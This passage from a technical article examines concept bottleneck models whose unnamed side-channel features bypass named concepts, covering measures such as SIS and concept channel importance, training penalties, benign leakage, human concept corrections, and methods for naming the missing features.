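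A measured SIS is also only an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent observations, applies to a test set of n inputs. It puts the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For 1,000 inputs, ε is 0.043, so a measured SIS of 60% has a 95% interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra report 58% to 62%, which appears to be an error, since an interval that narrow would require about 4,600 inputs. Even the usual normal approximation, which is less conservative than Hoeffding's inequality, gives about ±3 points for 1,000 inputs.

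### What the score leaves out

SIS compares only final answers, so it misses changes in confidence. In group A, the concept part of a PCBM-h gives "mammal" a score of 3.9 (98% probability). A residual of −3.8 would reduce the probability to 52%. Because the answer would still be "mammal", SIS would count the prediction as independent of the side channel, even though a doctor or engineer would treat a 52% answer very differently from a 98% one.

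Two modes can also agree for different reasons. Suppose the developer sent all 1,000 animals to the black box. Its answers differ from the concept-based answers on 90 animals in group C, at most 20 in group A and at most 29 in group B, so the SIS would be at least 86% even though the black box produced every answer.

Unbalanced classes can also inflate the score. In a task where 98% of inputs belong to one class, a model that ignores its concepts completely will give the same answer to every input when its side channel is off. If that answer is the common class, the SIS will be about 98%. It therefore helps to report how often the default answers match the most common one alongside the SIS.

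### Penalising reliance during training

Debot and Marra also use the difference between the two modes as a penalty. For each training example, their objective is to maximise

log p(y|c,x) + α × log p(c|x) − β × D

where D is a measure of how far apart the label probabilities are in the two modes. The first term rewards the right label, the second rewards the right concepts, and β sets the price of using the side channel. At β = 0 the penalty disappears. Because D compares probabilities, it also discourages the changes in confidence that SIS leaves out.

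A simplified case shows what β does. Suppose there are two classes and the unnamed features always identify the right one. The concepts alone give the right class a probability of p, and the side channel can raise it to q. If D is the difference q − p, the part of the objective that depends on q is

ln q − β(q − p)

Raising q improves this as long as 1/q is greater than β, so q stops rising at 1/β. With β = 1.25, the side channel would raise a hedgehog's probability of being a mammal from 45% to 80%. It would not change the probability for the mammals in group A, which is already 98%. With β above 2, the side channel could not raise any probability past 50%, so it would no longer change any answers. Real training is more complicated because the unnamed features are imperfect and the concept part also adapts, but β still sets how much an unnamed feature must contribute to be worth using.

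When Debot and Marra use the penalty, they learn p(z) along with the rest of the model instead of computing it by averaging. This saves computation and lets CMR apply its whole list of rules at once in bottleneck mode. With averaging, CMR would still apply one rule at a time, and only the choice of rule would be uncertain.

### Results on faces and handwritten digits

Debot and Marra tested the penalty on the five models in the table above, with values of β up to 5, using two datasets, CelebA and MNIST-Addition. All the models passed on yes-or-no concepts, so the concept scores themselves couldn't leak. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities annotated with attributes such as blond hair. They used three of the attributes ("male", "young" and "attractive") as labels and the rest as concepts. These concepts do not fully determine the labels. MNIST-Addition is the digit-adding task from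 the previous section.

Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS on both datasets. On MNIST-Addition, models with neural label predictors trained with the penalty reached high accuracy while barely using their side channels. On CelebA, the penalty produced a range of models, so a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher SIS.

Part of the measured improvement may come from how the side channel was switched off. The models trained with the penalty had a learned p(z), whereas the others received an average list of numbers that their label predictors had not been trained on. A neural network can respond erratically to unfamiliar input, which would lower the unpenalised models' SIS even where they made little use of unnamed features. The comparison would be fairer if those models had a learned p(z) too.

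On CelebA, the penalty only slightly reduced the accuracy of the hybrid CBM with a linear label predictor. The most accurate version with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Debot and Marra also examined the weights for the label "young". Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units without the penalty, but adding it moved most of the total weight from the side channel to the concepts, and the largest weights then belonged to concepts such as gray hair.

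Weights alone are weaker evidence than SIS because a model can halve the weight of an unnamed unit and double the unit's output without changing any answer. A yes-or-no concept can't be rescaled this way. The shift in weights is convincing here mainly because the penalty acts directly on the predictions.

On MNIST-Addition, the models with readable label predictors were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The hybrid with a linear label predictor classifies each possible sum separately as correct or incorrect. For the sum 9, it should output "yes" for the digit pairs (0, 9) and (1, 8), but "no" for (0, 8) and (1, 9). These four cases follow the same pattern as XOR, so a linear predictor can't get them all right. The model can only be accurate if it encodes combinations of digits in its side channel, which the penalty prevents.

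The conflict depends partly on how the model turns its scores into an answer. If it picked the sum with the highest score instead of accepting or rejecting each sum separately, a linear label predictor could add perfectly. It would give each possible sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², where a and b are the digits. This score is a linear function of the digit concepts and is highest when s = a + b.

CMR should have been able to avoid the conflict even with separate decisions. Ten rules of the form "the first digit is 0 and the second is 9" cover every way of making 9, and in bottleneck mode CMR outputs "yes" if any of its rules applies. But it didn't learn such rules in training. When Debot and Marra gave CMR rules taken from decision trees fitted to the true concepts and labels, its accuracy and SIS were both nearly perfect. So readable rules, named concepts and high accuracy were compatible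 on this task.

### Dropping the side channel at random

A simpler method is to switch the side channel off at random during training. CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, drops its entire side channel with probability p, so the label predictor must often use the concepts alone. Joint training otherwise gives the predictor no reason to prefer a concept over an unnamed copy of it. Dropping the side channel favors the concept, because a predictor that relied on the copy would fail whenever the channel was off.

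The same work introduces its own measure, Concept Channel Importance (CCI), which uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each channel's value is the average of how much it improves predictions by itself and how much it improves them when added to the other channel. CCI is the concept channel's value divided by the sum of both channels' values.

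The reptile example can illustrate the calculation, with accuracy as a simple stand-in for the paper's measure of performance. Accuracy is 59.5% when always answering "mammal", 88.5% with the concepts alone, and 96% with a side channel as good as the black box, whether or not the concepts are included. The concepts add 29 points alone and nothing on top of the side channel, for an average of 14.5. The side channel adds 36.5 points alone and 7.5 on top of the concepts, for an average of 22. The CCI is the concepts' average divided by the total gain, 14.5 / 36.5, or 0.40, which is below the minimum of 0.5 that *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends.

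In the CREAM experiments, more dropout raised CCI, and models with almost no dropout fell below 0.5. The recommended starting dropout rate is p = 0.8. On the bird photographs, CCI at this rate stayed above 0.5 even when only about a tenth of the concepts remained, but at p = 0.1 it fell below 0.5 once roughly 40% of the concepts were removed. With incomplete vocabularies, CREAM matched the black box even when p was close to 1.

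That last result also shows the method's weakness. Dropout trains the model to work without the side channel, but it does not penalize using the side channel when it is available. On the clothing images with an incomplete vocabulary, CREAM reached 92.4% accuracy, although the true concepts supported only 60%. At least 32% of its answers must therefore depend on the side channel, even though the dropout rate was chosen to keep the model interpretable by the CCI standard. A CCI above 0.5 means only that concepts contribute more than the side channel does, so a model can meet that standard and still rely heavily on unnamed features.

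Debot and Marra compared dropout with their penalty on CelebA and found that dropout raised SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. They also trained the concept part to predict the label by itself, with the side channel's output added to its score, but this raised SIS only slightly.

### Making the side channel independent of the concepts

If the unnamed features contained no information about the concepts, the label predictor would have to get that information from the concepts themselves. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways of separating, or "disentangling", the two:

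- A correlation penalty discourages linear relationships between the concepts and the unnamed units.
- Whitening transforms all the units, named and unnamed, so that they are approximately uncorrelated with one another.
- A mutual-information penalty also discourages nonlinear relationships.

Two quantities can still be dependent after the correlation between them is removed. Suppose an unnamed unit is 0 whenever a concept is absent, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability when the concept is present. Their correlation is zero, but squaring the unit's value shows exactly whether the concept is present.

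Zabounidis and colleagues tested which channel a model uses by replacing either its concept values or its unnamed features with those of another randomly chosen input. They ran the test on the bird photographs, with the complete vocabulary, and on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday images in 100 classes. The concepts for CIFAR-100 were 20 broader categories of five classes each, so even perfectly predicted concepts allow only 20% accuracy on their own. The table gives accuracy in percent.

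| Constraint on the side channel | CIFAR-100 | Random concepts | Random unnamed features | Birds | Random concepts | Random unnamed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 59 | 2 | 79 | 75 | 4 |
| Correlation penalty | 60 | 59 | 2 | 79 | 61 | 16 |
| Whitening | 60 | 59 | 2 | 79 | 60 | 22 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60 | 8 | 11 | 76 | 19 | 44 |

Without a constraint, the bird model hardly used its concepts, even though they fully determine the species. Its accuracy fell by only four points when it was given another bird's concepts, but fell almost to chance when its unnamed features were replaced with random ones. Only the mutual-information penalty changed this substantially on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, randomizing the unnamed features of the model with that penalty reduced its accuracy to 11%, the same as a plain CBM's, as expected if the unnamed features had supplied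 only what the categories lack.

The penalty reduced accuracy by three points on the birds and by five on the knee x-rays, where the model scored 67% against a plain CBM's 69%. It also reduced accuracy by three points when Zabounidis and colleagues used the crowdworkers' original bird annotations, which are noisy, because forcing a model to rely on unreliable concepts makes its answers worse.

Debot and Marra argue that independence between the side channel and the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation interpretability. Unnamed features unrelated to the concepts can still determine the answer, and on CIFAR-100 they account for most of the accuracy. Independence is also unnecessary because a label predictor may not use the side channel at all. In a model such as CMR, independence can even make the choice of rule random, because if the concepts contain everything relevant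 to the task, an independent side channel has no useful information for choosing one.

Another difficulty arises when the missing concept is related to the listed ones. In the reptile example, 79% of the animals without long legs are reptiles, compared with 2% of those with long legs. An unnamed unit that detected scales would therefore carry a lot of information about leg length, and a strict penalty would discourage the feature that the vocabulary lacks. Marcou and colleagues want the unnamed features to be related to the concepts without duplicating them. Their model learns how the two vary together, so correcting a concept can also update related unnamed features.

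### Limiting the size of the side channel

Another option is to give the side channel fewer units, which leaves it less room to duplicate the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues tested sizes from 1 to 64 units and found that, with the complete vocabularies, a larger unconstrained side channel made the models less responsive to their concepts.

The number of unnamed units only loosely limits how much information can bypass the concepts. A single yes-or-no unit can hold the entire label in a two-class task such as sorting reptiles from mammals. Eight such units have 256 combinations, enough to identify all 200 bird species, so the 20 units that Marcou and colleagues use by default are more than enough to bypass the concepts. The training objective also matters. In their experiments with 500 units, correcting the concepts had almost no effect on accuracy unless training included a loss that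 rewards the right answer after the concepts are corrected. With this loss, the model responded to corrections much as it did with 20 units.

### Why completeness doesn't measure reliance

A model can have a high completeness score without using its concepts. Havasi and colleagues' version of the score, which Debot and Marra criticise, compares predictions based on the real side channel with predictions based on a reconstruction of it from the concepts. If the reconstruction works equally well, the score is 1, which means the side channel contains nothing relevant beyond the concepts. But the label predictor could still be using the side channel instead of the concepts.

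The linear label predictor described earlier, which puts all its weight on one unnamed unit, has a completeness of 1 if the concepts fully determine that unit, even though it ignores every concept. The side channel of a Deep Concept Reasoner can hide the same problem behind a readable rule. For example, when five concepts are all present, the model might produce the rule "yes if all five are present". It could equally have produced "yes if the first is present" or simply "yes", and with that last rule the side channel alone would have decided the answer. All three rules give the right answer, and nothing in the model explains why it produced one rather than another.

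Conversely, a model's vocabulary can be clearly incomplete even though most of its answers don't depend on the fallback. In the reptile example, the two concepts supply only about 64% of the available information about the class, yet the model that uses a fallback for group C has an SIS of 91%. Leakage scores don't measure reliance either. The ECBM in *Measuring What Matters* had almost no leakage, although its uncorrected predictions didn't use the concepts.

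### Are models with side channels less interpretable by the usual measures?

Parisini and colleagues consider a model interpretable if people can trace each output to the values of meaningful concepts, and conclude that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that such claims can't be tested without an agreed measure, and that the usual measures don't support them. His example is a hybrid CBM with only 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, trained on birds. Its training strongly rewarded predicting the right label when all the concepts have their true values.

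This model's concept detectors were about as good as those of an independently trained CBM, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%, respectively. Its label accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for the CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as in two CBMs that differed only in their random starting values (4.45). Without the extra reward, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the CBM.

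The comparison is good evidence that the hybrid uses its most important concepts much as the CBM does. It doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together, since many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If the hybrid is no more accurate than the CBM once those units are switched off, the full hybrid's accuracy advantage over the CBM means that at least 25.7% of its answers depend on them. The hybrid's concept weights can therefore be as readable as the CBM's even when concepts can't fully explain a quarter or more of its answers.

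Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this kind of objection that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the alternative is a CBM with the same incomplete vocabulary and much lower accuracy. This is a strong argument for using the hybrid, but users also need to know which answers the concepts explain. Running the model on each input with and without the side channel would identify the answers that change, although the side channel may still add to the model's confidence in the others.

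## Can people still correct a model that uses unnamed features?

When a person corrects a concept, most models leave their unnamed features unchanged. Those features come from the same input that led the model to misjudge the concept, so they may contain the same mistake. Whether the answer changes then depends on how heavily the label predictor relies on the corrected concept compared with the unnamed features.

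### Why a correction may change nothing

Suppose a photograph shows a horse in tall grass, and a hybrid CBM scores "mammal" as

score = 2 × (long legs) + 5 × u − 3

Here u is an unnamed unit with values from 0 to 1, and a positive score means "mammal". The formula leaves out the tail. During training, u came to measure how much an animal looks like a mammal overall, leg length included. The grass hides the legs, so the detector sets "long legs" to 0, u is only 0.1, and the score is −2.5. A user who recognises the horse sets "long legs" to 1. The score rises to −0.5, but the answer is still "reptile". The correction should have been enough, because 98% of the long-legged animals in the reptile example are mammals. If the legs had been visible, u might have been 0.9 and the score 3.5.

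Corrections fail differently in a CBM with leaky concept scores. The user overwrites a score that also contains extra information, as with the tumour grade that also encoded signs of spread, so a correction can remove information the model needs. A CEM largely avoids this because a correction only switches between two vectors that the model computed from the same image, and both can carry the extra information.

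Espinosa Zarlenga compared several designs on the bird task with 22 of its 112 concepts. CEMs and hybrid CBMs with few unnamed units responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained CBM, or better. Three other models hardly responded: a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, a CEM trained without random interventions, and a jointly trained CBM with unbounded concept scores. With all 112 concepts, corrections made all these designs more accurate, although the CEM without random interventions gained very little. So a side channel can block corrections, and is more likely to when the vocabulary is incomplete, probably because using the unnamed path then reduces the training loss more.

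Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those correct values. In the reptile example, the minimum accuracy is 88.5% once both concepts are correct. The standard applies to every kind of input, including inputs unlike the training data. However, a model that is right 96% of the time and ignores every correction would still meet it.

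### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. If the vocabulary is incomplete, the label predictor needs information that faithful concept values cannot hold, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. He proposes arranging the extra information so that corrections still work, and calls this benign leakage.

The definition splits the representation of each concept i into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that it leaves alone, Rᵢ. Write R for all the residual parts together, Ĉ₋ᵢ for the full representations of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

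- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual parts contain everything the input says about the label beyond the concepts.
- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the reptile example, sufficiency requires the unnamed features to supply the 0.36 bits about an animal's class that leg and tail length don't provide. Localization requires each concept's part of the representation to add about as much information as the concept itself does. Once tail length is known, leg length gives another 0.60 bits about the class, so the "long legs" part should also add about 0.60 bits. If the unnamed features already contained leg length, the "long legs" part would add less, and correcting it would have less effect.

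But a strict localization condition rules out the feature that the reptile task needs. Suppose an unnamed unit detects scales without error, and scales always identify a reptile. Leg length then adds 0 bits to the rest of the representation instead of 0.60, so the condition fails, even though the model would classify every animal correctly. Penalties that force a side channel to be independent of the concepts have the same problem.

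Localization is also hard to train for directly, because it involves mutual information between long lists of numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore trains for sufficiency, with an extra loss called L_int. For each training example, the developer sets every concept to its true value, runs the label predictor again and measures the label loss:

L_int = average of −log p(y | true concept values, R)

Training then minimises the usual losses plus λ_int × L_int, where λ_int sets the weight of the new term. The extra run of the label predictor takes little compute, and it lengthened training by about 10% for a CEM.

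A short derivation connects this loss to sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and R are known:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so lowering the loss further means raising I(Y;R|C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. In the reptile example, L_int cannot fall below 0.36 bits with legs and tail alone. If the photograph determines the class, good unnamed features could reduce it to zero.

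The derivation partly assumes localization and does not establish it. An unnamed unit that copied the label would also bring L_int to zero, and corrections would then have no effect. Training therefore needs some other way to avoid that solution.

### The argument from simplicity

Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. Suppose "long legs" is set to its true value during training and the network must predict the right label. The network can use that value directly and learn to supply only the other information needed for the label. It could also ignore the value, work out leg length from the image and store it elsewhere, but it would still have to supply that other information. This second solution takes more learning for the same result, so a network under strong pressure from L_int should settle on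 the first and remain correctable.

He presents this as a hypothesis and supports it with a striking experiment. He took a black-box network, chose 22 units in its second-to-last layer, and set them to the true values of the 22 bird concepts whenever he computed L_int. There was no concept loss, so nothing directly trained the units to predict the concepts. The finished network became more accurate when he set those units to the correct values. Without corrections, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. That is well above the 50% of guessing, though far below the 94% or so of detectors trained on concept labels. (The annotations did enter the training, since L_int uses them.)

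With the same loss, all three designs that had ignored corrections on the birds began to respond to them. The loss also made hybrids and CEMs respond to corrections on a short vocabulary of animal concepts, on everyday photographs with 143 automatically generated concepts, and on birds with all 312 noisy attributes. However, it cannot recover information that a correction overwrites. On the nine animal concepts, a jointly trained CBM with L_int was more accurate than an independent CBM before any corrections, but its accuracy fell with the first corrections because they overwrote the leaked information.

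The argument is weakest where a network can predict the label without representing anything like the concepts. A black box already recognises birds without representing wing patterns as separate facts, and on a small training set it can memorise which image has which label. The true concept values then help little during training, however simple they are to read. On SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images for each, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off the side channel's units at random 75% of the time to keep it from memorising the training images. Simplicity bias may therefore not be enough to make a network use the concepts when data are scarce, which is common in specialised fields where concept labels are expensive.

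### Does a correctable model rest on its concepts?

The main test case is the hybrid CBM from the previous section, with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units. The extra reward in its training was L_int, with λ_int = 5. The hybrid was far more accurate than an independently trained CBM, yet the two shared on average 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species. The hybrid was also clearly correctable. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected.

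Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of weights is too weak to support his conclusion that the hybrid should count as interpretable if the independent CBM does. Suppose the five largest weights for a species are all 3, and each of the 500 unnamed units has a weight of 0.1. If all five concepts are present, they contribute 15 to the score. If the unnamed units all have a value of 1, they contribute 50. If the signs of the small weights were random, the units would mostly cancel out and contribute about 2. The list of the five largest weights is the same in both cases. He got similar results with longer and shorter lists, so the finding doesn't depend on using five, but those comparisons still don't account for the combined effect of many small weights.

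Debot and Marra make a more general objection. They argue that how well a model responds to corrections depends on how much it uses its concepts, whether the corrected representation still resembles the label predictor's training inputs, and the architecture. Only the first concerns whether answers rest on named concepts, and only in part, because a model may use its concepts heavily, and so respond well to corrections, while its side channel still carries much of the information about the label. They found that penalising use of the side channel makes models more responsive, but making a model more responsive need not reduce its use of the side channel.

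Parisini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from measuring leakage. If a model gets worse after corrections, it has leaked information, but improvement doesn't rule out leakage. Some of their CEMs leaked heavily yet lost no accuracy when given the true concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also found that training with corrections can itself cause leakage, which they call alignment leakage. In a CEM, a correct intervention always selects the vector, "present" or "absent", that matches the truth. The model can usually tell from the image which vector that will be, so training can lower the loss by putting more information about the label into it. This happened on the birds and one synthetic dataset, but not on two other synthetic datasets or on images of skin lesions. Where it happens, accuracy rises after a correction partly because the selected vector contains information about the label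 beyond what the concept itself implies.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is better than a far less accurate model, and cites user studies in which people were unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability. He also argues that no model with an incomplete vocabulary can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks.

That last argument confuses explaining a fact with explaining a model's answer. Without "scales", a CBM's concepts can't explain why a tortoise is a reptile, but they fully explain why the model called it one. The answer follows from the concept values on the screen, and a user can see that they are poor grounds for it. With the hybrid, the user may get a better answer but be unable to tell what produced it. That is probably a good exchange for a bird-watching app, but a doctor who has to sign off on a treatment may prefer a weaker answer with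 visible grounds, or no answer.

A developer could settle much of this dispute by setting all 22 concepts to their true values and running the hybrid twice, once with its unnamed units on and once with them off, as for the SIS. According to Marcou and colleagues, the true values of a 22-concept vocabulary support an accuracy of about 85% on these birds. If the hybrid stayed close to 85% with the units off, its concepts would be contributing as much accuracy as they can, and the unnamed units would only add to it. That would support the claim that the leakage is benign. If accuracy fell to 30%, the label predictor would depend on unnamed features even for birds that the concepts identify, and Debot and Marra would be right about this model. The share of answers that differ between the two runs would also show how often the outcome depends on the unnamed units, which people cannot correct.

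Neither side has published this result. Espinosa Zarlenga reports the hybrid's accuracy after correction only with the unnamed units on, and Debot and Marra applied their score to faces and digits. The developer would also have to choose a value for the switched-off units that does not disturb the label predictor.

### Letting a correction update the unnamed features

In a hybrid CBM trained with L_int, the label predictor learns to give weight to corrections, but the corrections don't change the unnamed units, so the horse's u would stay at 0.1. Marcou and colleagues (October 2026) address this with the Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model (Res-SCBM), which updates the unnamed units whenever someone corrects a related concept.

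The model treats the scores of the concepts and the unnamed units as uncertain and correlated. For each image, it predicts a mean for every score and a covariance for every pair, which define a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve over many variables. If two scores have a positive covariance and one is higher than its predicted mean, the other probably is too. The model then draws 100 samples of the scores, turns each score into a yes or no, and passes the results to a linear label predictor.

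A correction works in two steps. The model replaces the concept's score with a typical high or low value for that concept, taken from the 95th or 5th percentile of its predicted probabilities on the training images. It then updates the unnamed scores with the standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian:

new mean of z_r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

new covariance of z_r = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr

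Here z_c holds the corrected concept scores and z_r holds the scores of the unnamed features. μ_c and μ_r are their means before the correction, and the Σ terms are the covariances within and between the two groups.

With one concept and one unnamed unit, these are ordinary numbers. Suppose that for the horse in the grass, the score for "long legs" has a mean of −1 (a probability of 27%) and a variance of 2. The unnamed unit has a mean of −0.5 (38%) and a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two is 1. A user confirms that the horse has long legs, and the model sets that score to 3 (95%). The unit's new mean is

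−0.5 + (1/2) × (3 − (−1)) = 1.5

which corresponds to a probability of 82%. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5, so the model has also become surer of the unit's value. If the covariance were 0.1, the mean would move only to −0.3 (43%). At zero it wouldn't move at all, and the model would behave like a hybrid CBM.

The mechanism therefore works only if the model learns substantial covariances, which Marcou and colleagues acknowledge as a weak point. Conditioning uses only the covariance for the photograph at hand, which describes whether an error in one score tends to come with an error in the other. Long legs and a high value of u may go together across thousands of photographs simply because the network predicts high means for both when the photograph shows a horse, but conditioning doesn't use that pattern. One of the training losses also works against the mechanism by pushing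 direct links between pairs of scores towards zero, to prevent the model from learning spurious ones.

Size is another limit. With 22 concepts and 20 unnamed units, the model has to predict 903 variances and covariances for each image, and with 500 unnamed units it has to predict 136,503.

On the bird data with 22 concepts, Res-SCBM with 20 unnamed units and L_int started at 68.2% accuracy and rose above 90% when all concepts were correct. A CEM ended slightly higher, but Res-SCBM did better after the first few corrections, which matters because a radiologist or an engineer will rarely check more than a few concepts. Without L_int, Res-SCBM started at 64.4% and gained less from corrections.

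The result also gives a lower bound on how much the corrected model depends on unnamed features. The 22 true concept values support only about 85% accuracy, so at least five answers in a hundred must still depend on the side channel when every concept is right. This dependence is expected when a side channel works as intended.

With 500 unnamed units, as the previous section reported, corrections raised accuracy only if training included L_int. But predictions for the remaining concepts improved at a similar rate with and without L_int. Corrections spread through the Gaussian to other concepts either way, and without L_int the label predictor barely used the corrections.

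So L_int accounts for much of the success, and it is unclear how much updating the unnamed units adds. Finding out would require comparing Res-SCBM with a model that has the same loss but fixes the covariances between concepts and unnamed units at zero. Marcou and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Updating can also do harm. On both versions of the animal dataset, the first few corrections slightly worsened concept predictions overall, before further corrections improved them. On the version with all 85 concepts, Res-SCBM's label accuracy stayed below the 100% that a linear predictor reaches from the true values, even with every concept corrected. This suggests that a side channel can reduce accuracy when the named concepts are already enough to predict the label.

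Nobody can say what the right value of an unnamed unit is, so in practice a Res-SCBM user can't correct one directly, although the model allows it and the Gaussian would pass the change on to the concepts. An unnamed unit's value can improve only when someone corrects a concept they can check. That can't help the ten reptiles in group A, because the model already has their legs and tails right.

### When the side channel itself goes wrong

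In the cases so far, the unnamed features have carried useful information that a correction should leave intact. On inputs unlike the training data, they may carry misleading information, which a correction also leaves intact. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They give the example of a noisy x-ray that an expert can still read. The expert's corrections should make up for the noise, as they do in a plain CBM.

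They demonstrated the effect by adding mild random noise to bird photographs and correcting more and more concepts. Once every concept was correct, a plain CBM was equally accurate on clean and noisy photographs, because each correction replaces a concept's score with a constant and nothing from the photograph is left after the last one. A CEM was still significantly less accurate on the noisy photographs. The corrections had selected the right vector for each concept, but the model had computed those vectors from a noisy image. When the researchers plotted the corrected representations, clean and noisy photographs still formed separate groups.

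The conflict is hard to avoid. A model can make up for missing concepts only if information from the image still reaches the label predictor after a person has corrected everything, but to be safe on unfamiliar inputs, a fully corrected representation should be the same whatever the image looked like. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off and designed MixCEM to soften it (the section on single inputs describes its gate on unnamed features).

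When the detector is very unsure about a concept, the gate removes almost all of the residual and leaves the fixed vector, which is the same for every image. A correction then works almost as it does in a plain CBM, by inserting a constant. Because the gate depends on the detector's probabilities, the researchers calibrate them after training, so that predictions made with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

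Suppose someone confirms a concept on a noisy photograph. The fixed vector adds 1 to the correct species' score, but the noise has corrupted the residual, which would subtract 3 at full strength.

| Probability from the detector | Share of the residual that passes | Effect on the correct species' score |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, as in a CEM | 100% | −2.00 |
| 70% | 12% | +0.64 |
| 98% | 86% | −1.58 |

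With a detector at 70%, the gate blocks most of the misleading information and the correction works as intended, but at 98% most of it gets through, and the score is still too low after someone confirms the concept.

Whether people can still correct the model therefore depends on whether the detectors become less certain when the input is unfamiliar. They did when noise was added, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM gained more from corrections than competing models on both clean and shifted inputs. Other changes may leave the detectors certain. Suppose the side channel has learned that animals photographed on grass are usually mammals, and the model then receives pictures of tortoises on a lawn. Short legs and short tails are easy to detect, so the gate stays open and the misleading background information passes through almost unchanged. The gate also works on each concept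 separately, so if noise obscures the legs but not the tail, misleading information can still get through with the tail concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga treats false cues of this kind as a legitimate worry about neural networks in general, not about leakage in particular. Such cues do arise in neural networks generally, but a side channel can prevent a person from removing their influence by correcting concepts. In a CBM with an independently trained label predictor, a misleading background can distort the answer only by distorting a concept value, so a user who corrects all the values removes its influence completely. With a side channel, the answer can still depend on the background after the user has corrected every value.

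## When can the missing features be given names instead?

If a developer could find out what an unnamed unit detects and add that property to the vocabulary, people could check and correct it like any other concept. The model would then need a side channel only while the developer was looking for the gap.

### From residual directions to words

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds such a method on CLIP, the kind of image-text model that many annotation-free CBMs use. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so every word gives a direction that can serve as a concept.

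The method needs two lists of words. The base list is the starting vocabulary, which combines general visual concepts with words that a knowledge graph links to the class names. The candidate list is larger and contains nouns and adjectives from descriptions of everyday photographs. The method then works as follows:

1. It adds several unnamed directions with random starting values. The model's output is g(Wh) + r(Uh), where h is the image's list of numbers, W holds the word directions, U holds the unnamed ones, and g and r are linear predictors.
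2. As in PCBM-h, the concept part comes first. For each batch of images, the method trains g alone, then freezes it and trains U and r.
3. It deletes one unnamed direction and adds a new direction v to the vocabulary. This starts at the average of the existing concept directions, plus some noise.
4. It trains v to improve the concept part's predictions and to stay close to real words. The penalty is 1 minus the average similarity between v and its five nearest candidates.
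5. It retrains the remaining unnamed directions and repeats steps 3 to 5 until none are left.

Shang and colleagues describe this as translating the unnamed directions into words, but the new direction, v, doesn't start from the unnamed direction it replaces. In their equations, the loss that trains v doesn't include the unnamed directions either. Those directions show how much accuracy is missing, and v learns the missing information from the concept part's errors.

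The table shows percent accuracy on five groups of images from LAD, a dataset with annotated attributes, and on the CUB bird dataset. The black box is a linear predictor that uses all of CLIP's numbers.

| Images | Base list | After discovery | CBM with annotated concepts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 94.3 |
| Electronics | 77.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 86.6 |
| Fruits | 43.6 | 66.2 | 55.4 | 73.9 |
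| Hairstyles | 14.3 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 49.2 |
| Vehicles | 75.5 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 86.7 |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 72.1 |

Discovery closed about three quarters of the gap to the black-box model on fruits but only a fifth on birds. Shang and colleagues suspect that common words can't express the small differences between similar species, and suggest using a specialised list of candidate words. The method can therefore name a missing concept only if someone has put a suitable word on the list.

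Two of the words it found were "rough", which helped to separate hawthorns from peaches, and "nectar", which helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies. Hawthorns are rougher than peaches, but nectar is rarely visible in a photograph of a bee. CLIP learned from images and their captions, so its direction for "nectar" probably responds to the flowers that bees sit on.

### Why a useful word can be the wrong name

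Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, search for missing words in the weights of a trained classifier. Their model, OpenCBM, learns image features that line up with CLIP's space, and its classifier has one list of weights, v_c, for each class c. A user can choose any words, and the method rebuilds v_c from their directions t_i as closely as it can. The part it can't rebuild is the residual:

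R_c = v_c − Σ α_ci t_i

where α_ci is the weight of word i for class c. The search picks the word from a large list whose direction has the highest absolute cosine similarity with R_c. It subtracts the best multiple of that direction and repeats the process until the residual is small.

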